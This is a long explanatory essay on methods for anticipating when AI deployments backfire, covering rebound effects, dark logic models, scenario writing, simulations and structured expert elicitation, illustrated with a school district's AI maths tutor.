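Writers on AI and energy often treat a rebound as a backfire. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) uses "rebound effect" and "Jevons' Paradox" as synonyms. One of its examples is Meta, which found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses.

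The global figures look similar. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that data centres used 17 percent more electricity that year. According to Enlit, an energy trade publication, the agency also found that demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent, although the energy needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year.

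If those last two figures are right, the number of tasks grew about fifteenfold. Whether efficiency backfired depends on how many tasks people would have run without it. Without the efficiency gains, total energy use would have been lower only if the number of tasks had grown by less than 50 percent. That is possible, since many current uses would be too expensive at the old energy cost. But AI also became more capable and more popular, which would have increased demand anyway.

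Whether greater efficiency backfires by raising total energy use depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the price of a task falls in line with its energy use, efficiency backfires only when the elasticity is above 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites recent estimates for cloud computing that mostly lie between 0.5 and 0.94. At an elasticity of 0.9, halving the energy and price of a task would lead people to run 87 percent more tasks, which would cancel most of the savings but still leave total energy use 7 percent lower. Demand for AI may respond more strongly to price than demand for cloud computing, so these estimates don't rule out a backfire.

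AI can also save energy elsewhere, for example by planning shorter delivery routes. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) calculates that when AI cuts the energy needed per unit of output by a fraction η, total energy use rises only if demand grows by more than η/(1 − η) in response. UPS measured fuel savings of 8 to 10 percent from its route-planning software. At 10 percent, the software would have to increase deliveries by more than 11 percent to raise total fuel use. The same formula gives the threshold for the email filter if fuel is replaced by scams that get through.

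Even a rise in total electricity use is a backfire only if the greater efficiency was meant to save electricity rather than serve more customers.

### Dark logic models

Formulas like these cover one cause at a time, but a real deployment can trigger several. Evaluators of public programmes often draw a logic model, a diagram of the steps by which a programme should produce its benefits. Bonell and colleagues propose also drawing a dark logic model, which shows the steps by which the programme could do harm. They developed the idea after one of them led the evaluation of the English youth programme that appeared to increase teenage pregnancy.

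The Young People's Development Programme offered teenagers aged 13 to 15 extra education, sports, arts and mentoring at 27 sites. Teachers and social workers referred teenagers they thought were at risk. The evaluators compared 1,637 participants with 1,087 young people at 27 similar sites without the programme. According to CYP Now's *Youth project may have increased teenage pregnancies*, 16 percent of young women in the programme became pregnant, against 6 percent in the comparison group. A large gap remained after the evaluators adjusted for other differences. The study wasn't randomised, and many participants dropped out of it, so the programme group may have been at higher risk from the start. The evaluators concluded that the programme was at best ineffective and probably harmful. They had no hypotheses about harm beforehand, so they couldn't test why it had happened.

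Bonell and colleagues illustrate the method's three steps by applying them to the programme in retrospect. The evaluator first asks how people might respond to the rules and pressures around them. The government had set targets for recruiting and keeping participants but cared less about whether sites followed the programme's design. Staff met the targets by taking pupils whose schools sent them to the programme instead of normal lessons, and those pupils may have come to see themselves as troublemakers.

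The next step is to compare the programme with similar ones that worked and similar ones that did harm. CAS-Carrera, an American programme with good results, had not selected teenagers for risky behaviour. In some programmes that brought risk-taking teenagers together, the teenagers had encouraged one another to take risks.

Finally, the evaluator talks to people who know the local conditions. Site managers might have told the evaluator that staff were anxious about recruitment, and that many saw the programme mainly as a way to pay for work they were already doing.

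All of this is plausible, but harm is much easier to explain after it has happened. The more telling evidence is how rarely anyone had tried to anticipate it. Bonell and colleagues checked 43 protocols for evaluations funded by Britain's main funder of such research. Fourteen didn't mention harm, and only one included plans to study how harm might come about. Some teams have since written dark logic models in advance, as in *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the protocol for a trial that trains local volunteers as alcohol health champions.

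### Checklists and a sequence

It is hard to think of unintended effects without prompts, so other researchers have drawn up lists. Stratil and colleagues built the CONSEQUENT framework from 18 conceptual papers and 15 systematic reviews of unintended effects in public health. It lists eight areas where consequences can appear, such as health, human rights and the environment, and eight mechanisms that can produce them, such as changes in behaviour, social norms and markets. The user draws a logic model, adds possible consequences and mechanisms from the lists, works out which groups they would affect, reads about similar programmes, and consults the people involved. These should include opponents, who have often thought hardest about how the programme could fail.

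The framework helps users find possible harms but doesn't rank them, and because it is so broad, most of what it finds will be side effects. The researchers tested it by classifying harms from four existing reviews, which shows that its categories are broad enough to cover those harms but not that it helps anyone foresee a harm.

The British government's communications service faced the problem of long lists when it introduced Assist, a generative AI tool that more than 200 government organisations now use. Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) sorts risks into six categories:

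- poor checking of the AI's output
- use of the tool for tasks it does badly
- emotional reactions and the signals that adopting AI sends
- disrupted ways of working
- ethics
- loss of human contact and excessive reliance on technology

The toolkit's users form a varied working group, use prompt questions to find risks, rank them by likelihood and severity, plan how to reduce and monitor them, and keep reviewing the list. The Assist team came up with more than 100 risks and cut them to 33. In one fictional case of backfire from the toolkit, an organisation automates all of an employee's easy tasks so that he can concentrate on difficult ones, but the easy tasks had given him a rest, and he becomes exhausted and less productive. According to the toolkit, likelihood and severity are hard to judge in advance. The team later demoted risks that it felt hadn't materialised and added new ones.

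Checklists don't show how a failure develops over time. David Woods and Sidney Dekker describe a six-step sequence that often follows when an organisation introduces powerful but opaque technology, and Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, applies it to generative AI. In one of his invented examples, developers first get an AI that writes code. Managers then expect more output, while the AI's code introduces subtle new errors. The developers cope by inventing private rules, such as never letting the AI change the login system. Nobody planned for these rules or set aside time for them, and reviews become shallower as the volume of code grows. Then a flaw that the rules don't cover gets through. Finally, because the private rules had made everything seem to run smoothly, managers blame the developer who should have caught the flaw.

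The last step matters for anyone who relies on incident records. A company that blames the developer will probably report a human error, and a researcher who reads the report won't learn that the AI had made the developer's job harder. Still, Allspaw made up the examples to see whether the pattern fits, and it fits easily. A company can't use it to judge how likely the fifth step is, or whether the time saved before then was worth it.

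### Stories that fit everything

We should be suspicious of a pattern that fits so easily. Hirschman found that opponents had predicted perverse effects from the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state, and a critic with a list of five causes can do the same for any AI system. The critic can say that an AI tutor will make pupils lazy if it gives them the answers, or frustrate them into giving up if it doesn't. Both stories are plausible, and neither gives a school district a reason to prefer either design. A vendor can tell equally plausible stories about confidence and motivation.

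The best reply is to require every causal story to state, in measurable terms, the point at which the effect switches between benefit and harm. Nobody can refute the claim that "workers may double-count the AI's evidence", but it becomes testable when restated as "a fully trusted AI with 90 percent overlap lowers accuracy if its capability is below 80 percent of the worker's." The ChatBench data show how a deployment can be well clear of the harmful side of such a threshold.

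Hirschman's point still partly holds. A threshold is only as good as the model behind it. The correlation-neglect model, for instance, assumes that the worker's skill stays the same, but over-reliance would erode it. Often nobody knows the values to put into the formula until the system is in use. The thresholds also tend to support Hirschman's view that reversals are rarer than partial offsets. To cause a backfire, the email filter has to make people 2.5 times as gullible, and the advice has to be wrong more than three quarters of the time. A planner who finds a cause should usually expect it to reduce the benefit, and should predict a backfire only with some reason to think that the threshold could be reached.

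### A dark logic model for the AI tutor

In the district's ordinary logic model, pupils get help as soon as they are stuck, so they learn more from each hour of practice and score 6 points higher on the year-end test.

The district can start with its own rules when looking for ways this could go wrong. It might promise the school board that every pupil will use the tutor for 40 minutes a day, or 120 hours a year. Like the youth programme's recruitment targets, this target rewards attendance rather than learning. Teachers can meet it by setting the tutor as routine work, and pupils can finish that work fastest by asking the tutor for the answers.

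The district can then estimate how much copying would cause a backfire. Suppose, for illustration, that ten hours of ordinary practice add 1 point to a pupil's score. Ten hours with the tutor add 1.5 points if the pupil tries each problem before asking for help, but only 0.3 if she copies the answers. If nobody copies, 120 hours with the tutor add 18 points instead of 12, the 6-point gain the district expects. If pupils copy a quarter of the time, the gain falls to 2.4 points. It reaches zero when they copy about 42 percent of the time, and if they copy half the time, they score 1.2 points lower than they would have with ordinary practice.

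The district can compare the tutor with school programmes that lowered the results they were meant to raise. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* mentions a British trial of Achievement for All, a school improvement programme that appeared to slow pupils' progress in reading. The district could check whether that programme took time away from ordinary teaching, as the tutor might.

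It should also consult teachers and especially pupils. Given an afternoon, a few 12-year-olds would probably find the quickest way to get an answer out of the tutor, and they may be more willing to explain it before the tutor counts towards their grades.

| Cause | How scores could fall | When it becomes a backfire | What to check before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Pupils copy answers and practise less | Copying takes up more than about 42% of tutor time | Logs from trial lessons |
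| Double-counting | A teacher treats the tutor's rating as a second opinion on a quiz she has already marked, and moves on too soon | The rating rests mostly on that quiz and is less accurate than her own judgement | Which data the rating uses |
| More risk | Teachers check on quiet pupils less because they expect the tutor to notice problems | The tutor finds fewer struggling pupils than the abandoned checks did | The tutor's list of struggling pupils against the teachers' lists |
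| Gaming | Pupils repeat easy exercises to collect minutes or badges | Easy exercises replace practice that taught them more | What the school and the tutor reward |
| Self-made data | The tutor underrates a pupil, gives her only easy problems and never discovers its mistake | She misses more of the tested material than she gains from extra practice | Whether every pupil gets some harder problems at random |
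| Cheaper use | Exercises cost nothing to set, so teachers set too many | The extra exercises crowd out better teaching | How teachers plan to use lesson time |

The figures for learning per hour are guesses, and the district can't improve them much without a trial. But within a few weeks it can measure how often pupils copy answers, and that may be enough to decide what to do. If pupils copy 5 percent of the time, the district can stop worrying about this cause even if its guesses are fairly inaccurate. If they copy 40 percent of the time, it should ask the vendor to make the tutor withhold each answer until the pupil has made a real attempt.

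## The case for writing scenarios and running simulations

The district's list of causes covers only failures someone had already thought of. People who favour writing scenarios see this as a weakness of any method that starts from past cases or familiar causes. A new kind of system may have no close precedent, so they want planners to consider a wider range of possibilities before asking which are likely.

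The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used the phrase "failure of imagination" for forecasts too limited to capture what is coming. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) found many such failures in 35 papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that had just begun to require a statement of each paper's wider impact. Some authors treated theoretical work as exempt. Others counted only damage to a company or a mass disaster as harm. One team wrote that a failure of its method would confuse researchers or engineers but have no ethical or social consequences. Boyarskaya and colleagues doubt that checklists are enough to prevent such failures, because a general list fits any particular system badly and can narrow what people look for.

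Computer scientists have taken up scenarios quickly. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) found 59 papers from the previous decade that used them to explore emerging technologies. The number published each year rose from about two before 2021 to 15 in 2024. Twenty-one of the 59 papers were mainly about AI.

### The futures wheel

The simplest technique, the futures wheel, needs only a large sheet of paper. Jerome Glenn invented it as a student in 1971 and describes it in *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021). A group writes an event in the middle of the sheet and asks what would follow from it. The answers, called first-order effects, form a ring around the event. The leader then tells the group to forget the original event and ask what would follow from each item in the ring. These second-order effects form another ring, and the group can go on to a third.

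In the worksheet from the European Commission's *Futures Wheel*, the group keeps ten first-order effects, two under each of five headings such as "social" and "economic". Every participant then adds one or two consequences to each effect, so six people would produce between 60 and 120 second-order effects in about ten minutes.

Some groups write down every suggested effect and prune the list later. Others follow a "rule of unanimity" and add an effect only if everyone finds it plausible. That rule keeps out wild speculation, but it also lets one sceptic veto an unwelcome risk, so a group looking for backfires should probably prune later.

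It should also look for chains that lead back to the centre. In Glenn's example, more highways bring more drivers, who cause more congestion, which leads to still more highways. If the highways were supposed to relieve congestion, the loop is a possible backfire. But the wheel doesn't show how strong the loop is or how soon it would start to matter.

### Stories by the people affected

A wheel can contain only what its participants know. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, therefore asked 119 news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union to write about generative AI in the news. Each wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead in their own society, with a main character from their own group and a plot that led to harm. The researchers paid a bonus for the stories they judged most creative, specific, believable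 and plausible.

This task covers any negative impact, so it will mostly produce side effects. To look for backfires, planners can choose the ending first. Futures researchers already write scenarios by starting from a target and working out how to reach it, and the same procedure works if the "target" is the failure. The planners write down the reversed outcome, with a number, a date and a population. They ask what must have happened just before it, and what must have led to that, until they reach a decision that somebody will make before launch. Then they tell the story forwards and check that each step follows from the last.

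Working backwards from an intended outcome leaves out side effects that don't contribute to it. As with a dark logic model, a plausible chain of events doesn't show that the outcome is likely.

### Brainstorming with an AI

Language models can help people list more possible harms with little extra effort. AHA!, a research tool from 2023, took a description of a deployment and produced examples of how it could harm different groups of people. Like most early tools of this kind, it served one person working alone. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested whether AI also helps teams.

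They first designed a tool with 28 people in five workshops. An early version posted its own ideas every few minutes, which participants found intrusive and patronising, so the final version offered ideas only when someone asked. Another 54 people then took part in ten workshops. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and they included researchers, students and people from private companies.

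Six teams considered a chatbot companion. Two used the futures wheel, two used empathy mapping (working out what a particular person would see, hear, think and feel), and two had no set method. One team in each pair had the AI tool. Four more teams considered a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Two used the wheel and two used empathy mapping, and again one team in each pair had the AI tool. Outside raters who worked in law or AI engineering scored the results.

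| System | AI help | Risks found | Plausibility (1–5) | Severity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | Yes | 96 | 3.86 | 3.56 |
| Chatbot companion | No | 80 | 3.56 | 3.30 |
| Kidney allocation | Yes | 46 | 3.70 | 3.51 |
| Kidney allocation | No | 42 | 3.65 | 3.53 |

For the chatbot, the teams with AI found 20 percent more risks, which raters judged more plausible and more severe but no more novel. For the kidney system, they found about 10 percent more, with no clear difference in plausibility or severity, although the risks were somewhat more specific to that use. Each combination of system, method and AI help had only one team, so a few talkative people could account for much of the difference.

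The kind of risk matters more here than the number. Govers and colleagues noticed that the AI mostly suggested failures of the model itself, while people suggested more risks that involve whole systems and develop over time. Backfires are often of the second kind, as when Chicago's gunshot alerts took up police officers' time. The chatbot teams with AI also ended up less anxious and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend, even though they had identified more risks and worse ones, possibly because they had also thought of more remedies.

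### Testing remedies on stories

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios to compare remedies. It starts with stories that GPT-4 wrote about three harms from AI in the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. The prompt, which appears in *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), was to write a story set in 2029 that depicts the harm without resolving it. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), members of the public read such stories and proposed remedies, one of which was that news publishers should disclose any use of AI.

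A language model rewrites each story as if a chosen set of remedies were in force. A model then rates both versions for severity and for the number of people affected, and the fall in the ratings counts as the benefit. The 31 possible remedies for political manipulation alone can be combined in more than 2 billion ways, so the researchers search the combinations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best sets found so far. The score used in the search can also include cost, as judged by the researchers, and what the public wants.

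When the search considered only harm, it chose 11 remedies on average and lowered severity by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. When it weighted harm, cost and public preference equally, it usually chose a single remedy and lowered severity by 1.28 points, almost three quarters as much. The additional remedies may add little, or a model required to write a better ending may do so whatever the remedy.

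To validate the model's ratings, the researchers had 109 Americans rate 18 scenarios. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. These correlations are fairly high, but in a larger set of scenarios the human raters hardly agreed with one another (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model can approximate the average opinion, but individual opinions vary widely around that average.

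The researchers say they measure perceived reductions in harm, not actual ones. Their method is also poorly suited to discovering policies that make things worse, because they define the rewritten story as one in which the policy has reduced the harm to some degree. A user could ask for a rewrite in which the policy fails, but the ratings would still measure only how bad that story seems.

### A simulated group

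In other simulations, nobody decides beforehand how the characters will respond. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) placed ten copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B in an imaginary residential facility run by an authority figure. Each copy, or agent, had its own age, job and personality, and spoke once in each of 15 rounds. Scripted events put the group under growing pressure, from social friction to sexual coercion and the punishment of anyone who resisted. In some runs, all ten agents had an "alignment" instruction to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Runs without the instruction showed what happened in its absence, a comparison that is much easier to make in a simulation than in a school.

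Fukui measured the result with a "collective pathology index":

index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Each term is the share of the agents' remarks that contain certain markers or keywords, and z means that Fukui expressed that share in standard deviations above or below an average. A high index is meant to indicate that a group's members withdraw into themselves, tolerate sexual content and fail to protect one another.

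The instruction lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. If the instruction was meant to lower the index, the Japanese result is a backfire within the simulation. Fukui's explanation is that 89 percent of protective remarks in Japanese appealed to group harmony, which does little to stop whoever is doing the harm. In English, only 41 percent did, and agents more often defended a particular person.

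The Japanese result is fragile. It comes from 15 runs with the instruction and 15 without, and the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.06 to 1.92. Fukui hadn't predicted the result or registered the study in advance. When Fukui repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model, the instruction again lowered the index in English, though not significantly for Qwen, and neither model showed the reversal in Japanese.

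The index is also open to question. In Japanese, the instruction increased protective speech, which on its own would have lowered the index, so the rise must have come from more private thoughts or more sexual content. An agent could add to the count of sexual content by naming the act it is refusing. The Japanese groups also behaved better than the English ones when measured by refusals. When an event forced intimacy on the group, 74 percent of the instructed agents refused in Japanese, compared with 37 percent in English.

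These results are not evidence about how Japanese people respond to safety rules, because the agents reproduce patterns from their training text, in one lurid situation, and the results vary by model. The experiment does suggest checking whether a system that works in English also works in the other languages its users speak. In Fukui's tests across 16 languages, the instruction lowered Llama's index in only eight.

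### From forecasts to triggers

A long list of scenarios is of little use until someone decides which ones deserve a plan. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider this problem in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Their subject is AI that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades, and nobody can yet check them. The RAND team advises planners to use the forecasts to structure scenarios rather than argue over exact probabilities. Defence planners already prepare this way for contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with. The team also wants forecasts to be conditional, because a planner who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening doesn't know whether any decision would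 change that chance.

Plans should have observable triggers for reassessment. For example, if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research, any plan that assumes slow progress needs revision. Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute their meaning once a system has crossed them. A fixed response seems easier to defend for small decisions, such as a school district's choice of software, because the district knows what it is measuring and can resume using the software after a pause.

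### Vivid stories, unchecked stories

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing even as it makes the story less probable. Suppose a story about how an AI tutor fails has five steps, each with a 70 percent chance of following from the one before. The whole story has a probability of about 17 percent, but a reader who has followed every step may think it more likely than the bare claim that scores will fall. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Scenarios can encourage it because, as Kieslich and colleagues note, audiences trust scenarios with plausible plots and compelling characters. Glenn also warns against treating the possible effects on a futures wheel as predictions.

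Vividness also affects which harms people write about, so a set of stories, like an incident database, may miss the quiet backfires.

Few researchers have checked scenarios against later events. The stories that Kieslich and colleagues collected in 2023 take place in 2028, so it is too early to judge them. In the brainstorming study, raters judged whether each risk was plausible, and they may share the teams' blind spots.

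Defenders reply that scenarios aren't predictions. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) describes the purpose of scenarios as identifying a range of possible futures instead of one fixed outcome. On this view, a good set of scenarios covers what might happen, and a scenario hasn't failed just because it never comes true.

This fairly answers the complaint about probability, provided that people use scenarios to justify checks, not bans. Scenario writers still need to test their work, because coverage can fail too. After a backfire, anyone can look up whether it was on the list, but they should also look at the list's length, since a list of a thousand harms will include almost anything and be of little use. Coverage also depends on who writes the scenarios. Barnett and colleagues, in their review of scenario research, quote the verdict that "scenarios are always selective and political".

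### Scenarios for the AI tutor

The district invites a few teachers, pupils and parents to an afternoon workshop. It writes "In May, our pupils score 1.5 points lower than they would have without the tutor" in the middle of a sheet of paper. The group works backwards from this outcome and decides that pupils must have practised less, had worse lessons or lost help from somewhere else. The district's list of causes already covers practice and lessons, but not other help.

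A father says he might stop sitting down with his son over homework if the school provided a tutor. A teacher imagines the after-school homework club emptying in October and the school closing it in January to save money. A girl who speaks Spanish at home would use the tutor in Spanish, and wonders whether it would teach long division the way her class does.

The group can put rough numbers on the teacher's story. If 80 of a school's 400 pupils attend the club and it adds 5 points to each member's score, closing it would lower the school's average by 1 point. If the tutor adds 2 points to every pupil's score, the average still rises by 1 point overall, but the tutor has backfired for the club's former members, who end up 3 points worse off.

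Each scenario then gets a trigger and a response. The thresholds here are only examples.

| Scenario | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The homework club empties | Attendance falls to half its September level | Keep the club open until May and ask pupils why they left |
| Parents help less | A fifth of parents say so in a November survey | Tell parents what the tutor doesn't cover |
| The Spanish version teaches other methods | Pupils who use it do worse than similar classmates on the same quiz | Have a bilingual maths teacher review its explanations |
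| The tutor breaks down before the test | Any failure that lasts more than a day | Hand out printed exercises prepared in advance |

Once the group has finished its own list, it could ask a language model for additions. It could also have a model play 100 pupils who try to get answers out of the tutor, half of them in Spanish. That might expose weaknesses in a few hours, but it wouldn't show how much real pupils would learn. The group also can't use the workshop to settle whether to promise the homework club another year of funding, because that depends partly on how likely the club is to lose its pupils.

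## The case for asking experts in a structured way

Whether the district should promise the homework club another year of funding depends on how likely the club is to close without it. Suppose the promise costs $20,000 and would prevent a closure that would cost the district $100,000 in extra teaching. The promise is worth making if the club would otherwise have more than a 20 percent chance of closing. Neither scenarios nor incident databases show whether the chance is that high. People who favour expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements, point out that the district will have to rely on somebody's judgement anyway, so it may as well question knowledgeable people carefully and record their answers. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls formal elicitation one of the only ways to bring scientific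 knowledge together when policy can't wait for conclusive evidence.

*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) traces the first attempt to standardise the practice to a 1975 study of reactor safety by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study revealed large disagreements among the experts, which raised the question of whom to believe. Colson and Cooke think the ideal subject for elicitation is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which scientists could measure in theory but not in practice. A tutor's effect on next year's scores is a similar case, since nobody can measure it before that year is over.

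### Delphi and IDEA

In meetings, junior people tend to defer to senior ones, and the first number mentioned pulls other estimates towards it. The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer set out in 1963, avoids this by keeping the experts apart. The organisers send everyone the same questions, and the experts answer alone and give their reasons. The organisers then circulate the answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their answers. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can change their minds without embarrassment and consider an argument without knowing whether it came from a professor or a student.

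Many Delphi studies aim for consensus, which is a weakness because people can converge without learning anything. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) doesn't require agreement. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps. Each expert first makes a private estimate. The group then discusses the results with a facilitator, who might ask what could make the true figure very high or very low. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

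In one example, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the first-round guesses were 0.5 or lower, but the outlier raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their estimates, including the one who had given the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion is partly meant to catch cases like this, where someone may have misread the question.

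IDEA also sets out how experts express uncertainty. For a quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies within the range. Giving the extremes first keeps her from anchoring on her best guess. The organisers then convert all the ranges to the same level of confidence to make them comparable. Suppose an expert's best guess is that the AI tutor will raise scores by 3 points, and she is 60 percent sure that the true figure lies between −1 and 5. To get an 80 percent range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives about −2.3 to 5.7. For the probability of a single event, an expert gives the lowest, highest and best-guess figures but no confidence level.

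Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants, because accuracy improves little once a group has more than 6 to 12. They also advise against asking more than 15 to 20 questions in a day. Models of AI risk can easily require more. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used IDEA with nine cybersecurity experts, and each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses.

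### Testing the experts

Delphi and the basic form of IDEA don't check whether the experts estimate well. Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are very poor guides to who will judge well, and that the best guide is past performance on similar tasks.

Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, measures that performance directly. Along with the real questions, the experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each, an expert gives a median and a range that she thinks has a 90 percent chance of containing the truth. Over ten test questions, she should expect one true value to fall outside her ranges. A well-calibrated expert would have three or more such misses about 7 percent of the time, and five or more only about 0.2 percent of the time. Her accuracy score is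 a probability of this kind, so a very low score means that a well-calibrated expert would rarely do so badly by chance.

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. The organisers weight each expert in proportion to the product of the two scores, but give no weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off. Accuracy scores vary much more than narrowness scores, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

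Colson and Cooke illustrate the method with a study of the Great Lakes that, like any claim of backfire, depended on a counterfactual. Nine experts estimated what fishing and other benefits of the lakes would have been worth if the St Lawrence Seaway had never opened and ocean-going ships had never brought in invasive species. They also answered 13 test questions about 2006 figures that government agencies had not yet published. Two experts had accuracy scores of 0.45 and 0.10. The other seven, though also established specialists, scored below 0.001 and received no weight. An equally weighted pool of all nine scored 0.04, and a pool of the best two scored 0.93. The two pools gave similar central estimates, but the equally weighted ranges were on average 34 percent wider.

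The Great Lakes panel wasn't unusually bad. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of 322 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of these studies, but they used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge them. When they set the weights with some of the questions and judged them on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33.

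This is good evidence that people who do well on some test questions will do well on others. There is much less evidence about the questions organisers care about, because organisers rarely learn the answers. None of the 33 studies had later data on its real questions, and only two of the 45 studies in an older collection did. The test questions therefore need to resemble the real ones closely. How well experts answer general-knowledge questions, such as what the population of Venice is, doesn't predict how well they will do in their own field.

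### What 272 experts expect from AI

The Delphi method has already produced probabilities for a wide range of AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI-assisted weapons. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

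For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Someone who expected moderate harm but feared much worse could put 60 points on the middle level and 10 on the highest. The experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw how others had answered and why, and could revise their own answers.

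Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. Here are the four highest among the five risks that the panel rated most severe:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval for the panel's average | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
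| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

With mitigations, five risks remained above 10 percent: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 remained at 5 percent or more.

Saeri and colleagues urge caution about these figures, partly because of how they recruited the panel. Only 163 of the 826 people they approached directly or through referrals completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and they may worry most about the risks they specialise in. Among experts who gave their region, 79 percent were from Europe or North America.

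The scenarios were also vague. The researchers kept the description of mitigations short to avoid anchoring the experts on a particular budget, but one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another strict new laws. The drop from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not an estimate of what any specific policy would achieve.

Calibration is the most serious problem. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk who had no record of accurate forecasting. Such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they don't account for errors that all such experts share. Forecasting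 tournaments have produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, though with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

It would also be a mistake to add up the risks, because they overlap. A single AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both of the first two rows. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent only if the risks were independent. The experts weren't asked for a combined probability.

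The study's main limitation for anticipating backfires is that it asked how much harm each risk would cause, not whether particular deployments would defeat their own purpose. A high figure for environmental harm doesn't show whether more efficient chips will raise total energy use. Over-reliance, a common cause of backfire, ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the experts named the three risks that concerned them most. An AI tutor that slightly lowered every pupil's maths score would barely change either ranking.

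### Writing a question about backfire

"Will the AI tutor harm learning?" is a bad question for a panel because experts can read it differently, which is a common problem. One expert may think of test scores and another of curiosity. One may compare next year's pupils with last year's, and another with the same pupils taught without the tutor. Their probabilities could then differ even if they agreed about everything that would happen. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* of two flame retardants, the experts thought that different readings of the questions might have influenced the results. They also wanted an "I don't know" box, since not knowing is different from having low confidence.

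A question about backfire has to name the outcome, the comparison, the date and the threshold. The district could ask:

"Suppose 100 districts like ours gave this tutor to all their middle-school pupils in September 2027. In how many would the average score on the year-end maths test in May 2028 be at least 1 point lower than it would have been without the tutor?"

Hemming and colleagues recommend asking for frequencies like this because people misunderstand them less often than probabilities. The threshold is a choice. Any loss would be a backfire, but a loss of a tenth of a point wouldn't change the district's decision.

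The question is clear, but nobody will ever see the scores "without the tutor". *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking about quantities that experts might observe directly. If the district plans to give the tutor to a randomly chosen half of its schools, it can ask experts how likely those schools are to score at least 1 point lower than the others in May. Everyone can check the answer, although the schools with the tutor could also score lower by chance.

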